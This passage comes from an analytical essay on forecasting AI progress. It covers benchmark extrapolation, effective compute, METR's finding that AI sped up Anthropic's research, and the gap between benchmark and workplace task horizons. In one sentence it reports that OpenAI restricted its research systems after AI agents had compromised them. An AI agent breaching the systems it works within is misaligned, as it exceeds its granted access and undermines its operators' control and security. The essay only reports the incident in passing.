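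On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the limit estimated from earlier models was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more of the later models exceeded that estimate than expected because the actual limit had kept rising. Forecasts of mathematics scores based on the old curve would therefore have been too low. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so it tests whether the limit was stable over time, not whether the curve can predict the scores of larger models.

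Pretraining loss has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Lourie and colleagues (2026) also assume this link, but only while the data stay fixed. Patel and Han found that training data keep improving, so this condition rarely holds over several years.

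The benchmarks in these tests are also easy by current standards. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark used in most of these tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried earlier methods on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Success on the old benchmarks is encouraging but weak evidence about the tasks that matter most for forecasts of today's best models.

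### A predicted score is still not a multiple

Even a perfect forecast of a score doesn't show how many times more capable a model will be. Take an imaginary benchmark that follows the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, with an exponent of about 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −log(score):

| Compute | Score | Multiple of the previous score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
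| 100 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 1.2 |

Compute grows by the same factor in every row. On this particular test, the negative logarithm of the score also changes by a constant factor, but the score itself does not.

The multiple also depends on the length of the task. In the table of imaginary models at the start of this section, cutting the loss from 0.05 to 0.025 multiplies success by 1.03 on one step, 1.13 on five steps and 3.5 on fifty. All three multiples describe the same improvement, and no one of them is a better measure of the growth in capability than the others.

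The evidence supports short-range predictions for a known recipe and a specific measure. If a larger model uses the same data and design as smaller ones and about five times the compute, a developer can often predict its score on a familiar benchmark to within a few percentage points, as long as the smaller models already score above chance. Loss and some averages can be predicted over a wider range of compute. A forecast for 2030 also needs assumptions about future compute and recipes.

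## The causes of growth and whether they persist

A growth rate such as "tenfold a year" combines many separate changes into one number. Someone who knows only that number can project the growth forward, but can't tell what would make it stop.

Companies spend more on computing every year, and improvements in chips mean each dollar buys more operations. Researchers find methods that get the same capability from less compute, and occasionally they find a new kind of training, such as reinforcement learning. Recently, AI has also done some of the research.

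### Effective compute

Forecasters usually multiply the first three of these causes together:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company spends twice as much on its next training run, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given score to a third. Training compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4, or 2.8. Effective compute, which also counts the better methods, grows by a factor of 2.8 × 3, or 8.4.

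Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier work had found. O'Neill and colleagues list 4.8-fold yearly growth in training compute. Multiplying the two gives about 29-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

The next table shows how much depends on each input.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years |
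|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 times | 6 times | 29 times | 24,000 times |
| 4.8 times | 3 times | 14 times | 3,000 times |
| 2 times | 6 times | 12 times | 1,700 times |
| None | 6 times | 6 times | 216 times |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 27 times |

The fourth row is probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if compute stopped growing, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too.

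Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main cause of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If training compute had followed its long-run trend, a leading model that year would have taken roughly 10^27, at least ten times as many. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If those overestimates grew over the years, outsiders have also underestimated how fast efficiency rises.

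Some of Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, show capability rising with almost no change in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the research behind a small training run may still have used a lot of compute.

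### Counting the same gain twice

The table of doubling times that O'Neill and colleagues collected contains six annual multiples. Multiplying all six gives growth of about 880-fold a year, which is meaningless. Training compute grows partly because chips improve and investors pay for more of them, so the rows for chips and investment overlap with the row for training compute. Task length is one of the results that the inputs are supposed to explain, not an input itself.

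The mistake is harder to spot in the claim that the number of AIs we can run grows 25-fold a year. One way to reach that figure is to multiply 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models by a tenfold yearly fall in the compute that a model of fixed ability needs. This works if ability stays fixed. In practice, companies use part of the saving to run larger models or to let models think for longer. A forecaster who predicts 25 times as many AIs, each much better because of the same saving, counts that saving twice.

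Multiplying the sixfold efficiency estimate by a further factor for "new training methods" would be a similar error. Ho and colleagues work from benchmark scores, so their estimate should already include much of what reinforcement learning added, and the extra factor would count that gain twice. AI's help with research isn't a separate factor either, because it mostly makes efficiency grow faster.

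Revenue is both a result and a cause of growth in capability, since better models earn more and companies spend the money on compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats faster revenue growth at the leading companies as a possible sign of acceleration, with annualised growth rising from 3.2-fold to 4.7-fold and then eightfold. The increase is decent evidence that customers find the models more useful. But listing revenue and compute spending as separate causes would count much of the same money twice.

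The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, for example, is an input that people take for an output. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, adds that coding is only part of a researcher's job. If the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's output more than doubles in all of Kwa's economic models, which is still far short of an eightfold gain.

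### The change of pace in 2024

When one of the causes changes, the rate of growth should change too, and the best-documented change came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

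The timing matches only roughly, since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Lewis also suspects that newer benchmarks exaggerate the change, and that possibility remains open.

Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who includes the jump in the growth rate will project it again every year. Epoch AI couldn't determine the new rate precisely, because several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well.

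Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster trend would end once companies could no longer raise reinforcement learning's share of their compute so quickly. If a company's total training compute quadruples every year, and it raises reinforcement learning's share from 2% to 10% and then to 50% in successive years, that stage gets 20 times as much compute each year. After that, the share can at most double, and then compute for reinforcement learning grows only fourfold a year, in line with the total. The post estimated that companies could keep raising the share this quickly for probably not much more than another year, and that growth might return to the old seven-month doubling in 2027.

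The slowdown had not begun by November 2026. METR measured a doubling every 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the top score rose by about 20 points, compared with the 15 expected from the trend since 2024. Gemini's score had a margin of error from about 152 to 158, so the excess may be smaller, but even a score of 158 would mean a gain of 16 points.

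The post may still have been right about reinforcement learning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore have been slowing while gains from pretraining took over. If so, even a perfect understanding of reinforcement learning would not have been enough to predict overall progress.

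### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's help with research could matter more than any of these causes, because AI could help more as it improves. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from its report, the researchers saw data including test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and the amount spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

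Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which is a judgement about the company's overall pace on well-specified tasks and draws on non-public evidence.

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic now moves 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would still move about 1.2 times as fast as before.

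METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the scores to climb faster. Hiring, new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the change, but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits the idea that Claude's research work contributed, since the change began around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. At the start of 2026 Claude carried out almost none of Anthropic's research work from end to end, and by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising.

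Staff using the most capable internal model also told METR how much AI helped them, and on average they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double the estimate staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR finds them hard to interpret.

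METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

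The 1.9 therefore deserves more trust than the 80%. Outsiders have at least seen the AECI chart behind the 1.9, but they have seen very little of the reasoning behind the 80%, which is the number that bears on whether the faster pace will last.

### How much help it takes to double the pace

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Write s for the yearly growth in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and c for the same growth in training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two inputs, so its logarithm grows by s + c. To double that without any change in c, efficiency has to grow at a rate of 2s + c, which is

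(2s + c) / s = 2 + c/s

times the old rate. This is 3 if the two inputs used to contribute equally and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as efficiency. With the sixfold and 4.8-fold rates above, it is 2.9.

Researchers' labour is only one of the things needed to find better methods. They also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

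Making research go 2.9 times as fast without extra experiment compute then takes about eight (2.9²) times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten.

That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, though the match isn't strong evidence. The square comes from giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, five times the labour would be enough.

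Someone could therefore describe Anthropic in 2026 with a multiple of 12 for self-reported productivity, 8 for code or 1.9 for the pace of progress, but only the 1.9 belongs in a projection of capability.

By the same reasoning, a doubled pace doesn't sustain itself. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. If it rises faster than that, progress accelerates further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of such compounding leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But one year of measurements at one company can't show whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

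### Other explanations for the 1.9

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the line is steeper partly because of a single jump. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this gain, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and gets a good fit with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

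The recent line on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year, which puts the earlier pace at about 15. Ord attributes about 21 of those 29 points to the faster trend and the other 8 to the jump. A forecaster would therefore project another 29 points for the next year from METR's line, but only about 21 from Ord's reading.

Todd had raised a similar doubt in the spring, when Mythos was a single data point. He suggested that its gains might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. This could still be true despite METR's finding about compute, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but increase in uneven steps. Because the compute figures are redacted, outsiders can't tell how large the increase for Mythos was.

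METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version showed a speed-up of about two times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair reply to Ord, but it relies on evidence that readers can't examine.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It separates the ECI trend by company and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. Nobody credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's doubling, because they weren't good enough yet. The thread suggests that Anthropic's doubling may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived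 there later.

This explanation works only if the delay was long. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length before answering, eight months before the company's growth sped up. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past, which METR says could mean that the company was catching up. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result on public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

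Whichever account is right, a doubling at one company doesn't imply a doubling across the field. While Anthropic's scores were rising at 29 points a year, the industry's best score rose by about 20.

METR also gives reasons it could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. In mathematics, for example, scores rose hardly any faster while AI was solving famous open problems.

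### What could slow growth or speed it up

One-off gains may run out first. A company can get them by moving compute from one stage of training to another, catching up with a rival's method or using research it had saved up. Each of these produces a period of rapid growth that looks like a new trend while it lasts.

Chips, electricity and money also limit growth, but more slowly. In the figures that O'Neill and colleagues collected, training compute for leading models grew 4.8-fold a year while the installed computing power of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold, so the share of that hardware used by the largest training runs about doubled each year. At that rate, if the largest run used 1% of the hardware, the largest run a little over six years later would need all of it. Growth in training compute has to slow towards that of chip production well before then, and chip production depends on power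 supply and on how long investors keep paying.

These limits may not take effect soon. METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a shortage of algorithmic ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it received more information. A projection to the end of 2027 could easily be unaffected by limits that would make a projection to 2032 badly wrong.

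On the other hand, AI's share of research could keep growing, or someone could find another training method as useful as reinforcement learning. It is almost impossible to predict when such a discovery would happen. Forecasters who leave it out assume that nobody will make one, while those who simply extend the trend since 2019 assume, usually without noticing, that such discoveries will continue at the same rate.

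Companies and governments can also choose to go slower. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. At a growth rate of 29 AECI points a year, a six-week delay is a one-time loss of about three points.

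Anthropic also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. That could slow growth more, because the delay would apply to every new model. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October 2026, so at that rate its researchers would be using a model two or three versions old.

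## From test results to real work

Even with an exact forecast of test results, we would still have to estimate how well models will do the work that employers pay for. Models can be much better at tests than at jobs, and can improve at the two at different rates.

One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches incoming payments and avoids duplicates when the payments come in several currencies and from several time zones. Human experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis point out in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the full instructions run to 3,000 words. A programmer given the same assignment at a bank might spend the first week working out what the instructions should be.

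### How test tasks differ from jobs

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between METR's original tasks and real ones. A computer scores every METR task, so answers need a fixed format and leave little room for value judgements. The model works alone, without colleagues or competitors. It rarely has to manage a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, partly because METR would otherwise have to pay for more human attempts. Almost nothing in the task environment changes unless the model changes it, whereas an employee's colleagues may be editing the same code.

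They also scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors". The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to figures quoted in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts newsletter post on the study.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have made the messier half of its tasks the headline result, because no model passed more than 30% of them. That figure covers models up to early 2025 and is probably well out of date, since a model could hardly reach a 16-hour horizon while failing 70% of half the longer tasks. METR also found fairly consistent results across levels of messiness, which suggests that messiness lowers success without slowing improvement much, but this finding covers only the tidier half of the scale.

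Witkin also traced 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks in METR's test. Eleven had public solutions and ten more consisted of public tasks, so models may have seen some of them in training. Models can't memorise answers to new problems that come up at work. The effect on the trend may be small, though. Leaving out the public tasks shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of growth at the November 2026 rate.

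His harshest criticism is of the measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR found testers mainly through its staff's professional network and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work, though it also offered bonuses for speed. If this made every task look too long by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of METR's researchers has replied to critics of the method and thinks the central findings stand.

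### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Until recently, people made this argument without data from real jobs. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At an 80% success rate, agents completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons inferred from benchmarks were about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

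Google's figure comes from a chart for a single period, which the company released with its model Gemini Argon. OpenAI published more in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), which describes how an AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures. The company grouped the sessions by the estimated time a human would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. So nobody timed a person doing these tasks, and the success rates cover only work whose outcome the classifier could determine.

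The September figures also counted tasks on which people had helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A second report from 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
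| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) uses broader categories and reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A company's overall figure therefore depends on what its staff ask for. If they asked for more monitoring and less coding, the horizon would lengthen even if the models did not improve.

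The 33-fold gap may be overstated for several reasons, the most important being that the two sets of times may describe different people. METR's testers were skilled but new to the code, and METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten, leaving a gap of as little as about threefold.

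Some real assignments also can't be completed as written. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, which an employer can't do with real work. In its January revision, METR changed or removed tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, but any such correction is rough.

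The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too, because Naam inferred the horizons from capability scores, using the rule that every five ECI points double the horizon. The chart he reproduces shows a measured 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, although both companies may have been using stronger models by then.

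On the other hand, the gap may be larger than it looks. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep many that they expect the model to fail. The tasks they hand over also tend to be computer work at AI companies, which is close to what METR tests. The gap could be much larger, or just different, at a hospital or a law firm.

The evidence shows that an agent with a nine-hour benchmark horizon can't necessarily take over nine-hour jobs reliably, but it isn't strong enough to fix the ratio at 33. Agents with a 16-minute horizon can still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports an OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

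### A delay or a slower trend

A constant gap matters less for a forecast than its size suggests. If tasks at work are always 33 times shorter than test tasks at the same success rate, then

log2(work horizon) = log2(test horizon) − log2(33)

The last term is about 5.04. On a logarithmic chart, the line for real work runs parallel to the line for tests, about five doublings lower. Real work therefore reaches any given task length 5.04 × 3.6 months, or about 18 months, after the tests do. Google's 41-fold gap gives a delay of 19 months. With the older doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

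METR's past results give a similar delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on METR's tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives 20 minutes for o3, released that April. OpenAI's agents reached 16 minutes on real work in October 2026, 18 to 20 months after those releases.

A widening gap has much larger consequences, because performance at real work then grows more slowly than performance on tests. Second Thoughts compares this to manufacturing, where wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than solar panels. The table starts from 8.8 hours on tests and 16 minutes at work, and assumes that the test figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

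| 80% horizon | On tests | At work, doubling every 3.6 months | At work, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 8 months | 26 months | 52 months |
| A month (160 hours) | 15 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 46 months | 93 months |

In the third column, work is always 18 months behind. In the last column, the delay is 44 months for week-long tasks and more than five years for year-long ones. Someone who measures the gap once, as Google's chart allows, can't tell which column applies.

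Naam thinks the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, adding 18 months to a benchmark forecast won't correct it.

The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. Take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, and draw METR's kind of S-curve through the two percentages for each month. The curves give these horizons:

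| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Over a similar period, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose at 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian report. At five points per doubling, that predicts a doubling every 3.7 months. Progress on real work matched this rate at 25% success, but was somewhat slower at 50% and much slower at 80%. Agents had become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones.

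The 80% row is very fragile, because it extends the curve from tasks that take hours down to tasks that take minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 19 months would shrink to six, while the five months at 50% would hardly change. Naam had OpenAI's month-by-month charts, so his finding of slow growth at 80% deserves more weight than this row. But four months is a short period, in which the horizon would have only slightly more than doubled even on METR's trend.

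Impossible tasks distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as October's, this makes the measured 80% horizon 2.9 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times shorter. Impossible tasks would slow the horizon's growth only if their share rose. Researchers may well assign vaguer tasks as agents improve, which could raise that share. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work.

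OpenAI warns that the change in success rates may partly reflect which tasks people delegate. This could bias the rates in either direction, since researchers also learn what agents are good at and send them more of it. In July and August, the months Naam compares, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its research systems after agents had compromised them. Those restrictions could have lowered agents' success rates for reasons unrelated to their ability.

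The data therefore lean towards a widening gap at high success rates, but they come from one company and cover only a few months. They fit a five-month doubling at 50% success about as well as they fit Naam's pessimism at 80%, and doubling every five months is still more than fivefold growth a year.

### Is 50% success enough?

The most common objection to METR's chart also concerns the choice between 50% and 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus calls 50% a low bar. He says reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it. A model that had outgrown METR's tasks at 50% still had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%.

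Marcus concedes that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart, and Witkin also accepts that it improves at a similar rate. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose nearly tenfold, from about 25 minutes to four hours. The 50% horizon rose sevenfold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 16 hours, although METR revised its tasks in between. On METR's tests, then, models have reached a given horizon later under the stricter standard, but the trend hasn't been slower. OpenAI's data give reason to doubt that the same is true of real work. METR publishes no trend for 99% success, so this argument doesn't cover that standard.

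How much the missing reliability matters depends on how long the work takes to check, as a reader of Marcus's post pointed out. Suppose an agent gets a ten-hour task right half the time. If a person can check the result in an hour and redoes the failed tasks, they spend an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours per task instead of ten. If checking takes five hours, the average is ten and the agent saves no time. At 80% success, the averages fall to three and seven hours. If the output goes to a customer unchecked, even 80% is usually far too low.

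Checking agents' work can take considerable effort. TechRadar reports that some work by OpenAI's agents looks finished but contains mistakes that need substantial correction. Coding agents have nevertheless cut the time needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability* (2026) introduces a reliability test of 544 elementary tasks, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model has to get each task and its slight variations right every time. Google says leading models made significant progress on the test in six months. Reliability on simple tasks is therefore improving too, but no one has shown that it grows by a fixed multiple.

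### Tasks that need judgement

Checking a sum or running a program is far easier than judging whether a research question was worth asking. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks, so Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had measured might not extend beyond programming and mathematics.

For one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. For another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports these results and quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fell short, and said that a fuller picture would take much more work.

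These results show a present weakness but give little evidence of how fast it is disappearing. A growth rate can't be calculated from a score of zero, and a model can get better at most parts of designing an evaluation before it produces one that an expert would use. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. A forecaster who applies a multiple of the software horizon to such work is assuming a growth rate that nobody has measured there, though it would be just as unfounded to assume no growth.

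OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. One pretraining researcher said he was better than the AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

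## How past projections compare with what happened

The best-known extrapolation in the field is METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The trend predicted 2.9 doublings over the next 20 months, to about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, nearly four times as much. At the old rate, models would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

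Kwa and colleagues had given the doubling time a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Over 20 months, that implies a horizon of 5 to 12 hours, and the actual result was well above that range. Their faster estimate, a doubling time of 104 days based on the 2024 models alone, gave 58 hours, which was too high. A forecaster who drew a line halfway between the two trends on the logarithmic chart would have predicted about 20 hours, closer to the result than either.

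Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR's fitted figure in November was 3.6 months, which would have turned one hour into 47 over the same period. The two figures can differ because METR's fit uses many models, while this calculation uses two points from different sets of tasks. If the change of tasks made the 27-hour figure double or half what it should have been, the doubling time would be 5.3 or 3.5 months, both still shorter than seven.

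A poor choice of starting point can distort the doubling time more. The doubling time to November is 7.7 months when measured from the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The apparent sharp slowdown is unreliable because the error bar on that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the general public, himself and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly, as what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

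Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel of the Forecasting Research Institute that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming problems | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
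| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected higher scores than most people did on both benchmarks. He forecast that FrontierMath would reach 97% in 2030, and models came within three points of that more than three years early. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be his one overestimate. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

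The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium ones by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

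Some forecasts were nearly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. So these respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. But their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

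Forecasting is one of the skills that people have projected. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, it extended a linear trend in past scores and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026, about four months earlier than projected, which is fairly accurate for a linear projection.

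A similar contest shows how badly a straight line can do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pits a team of AI bots against professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores, where zero is a tie and negative numbers mean that the professionals won:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
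| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A line through the first four results would have put the bots below −30 by summer 2026. Instead, there was no statistically significant difference between the bots and the humans, although humans still took the top four individual places.

### Too low in February, about right in November

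On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end, but she raised her estimate in case growth had sped up (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By February she regretted the prediction.

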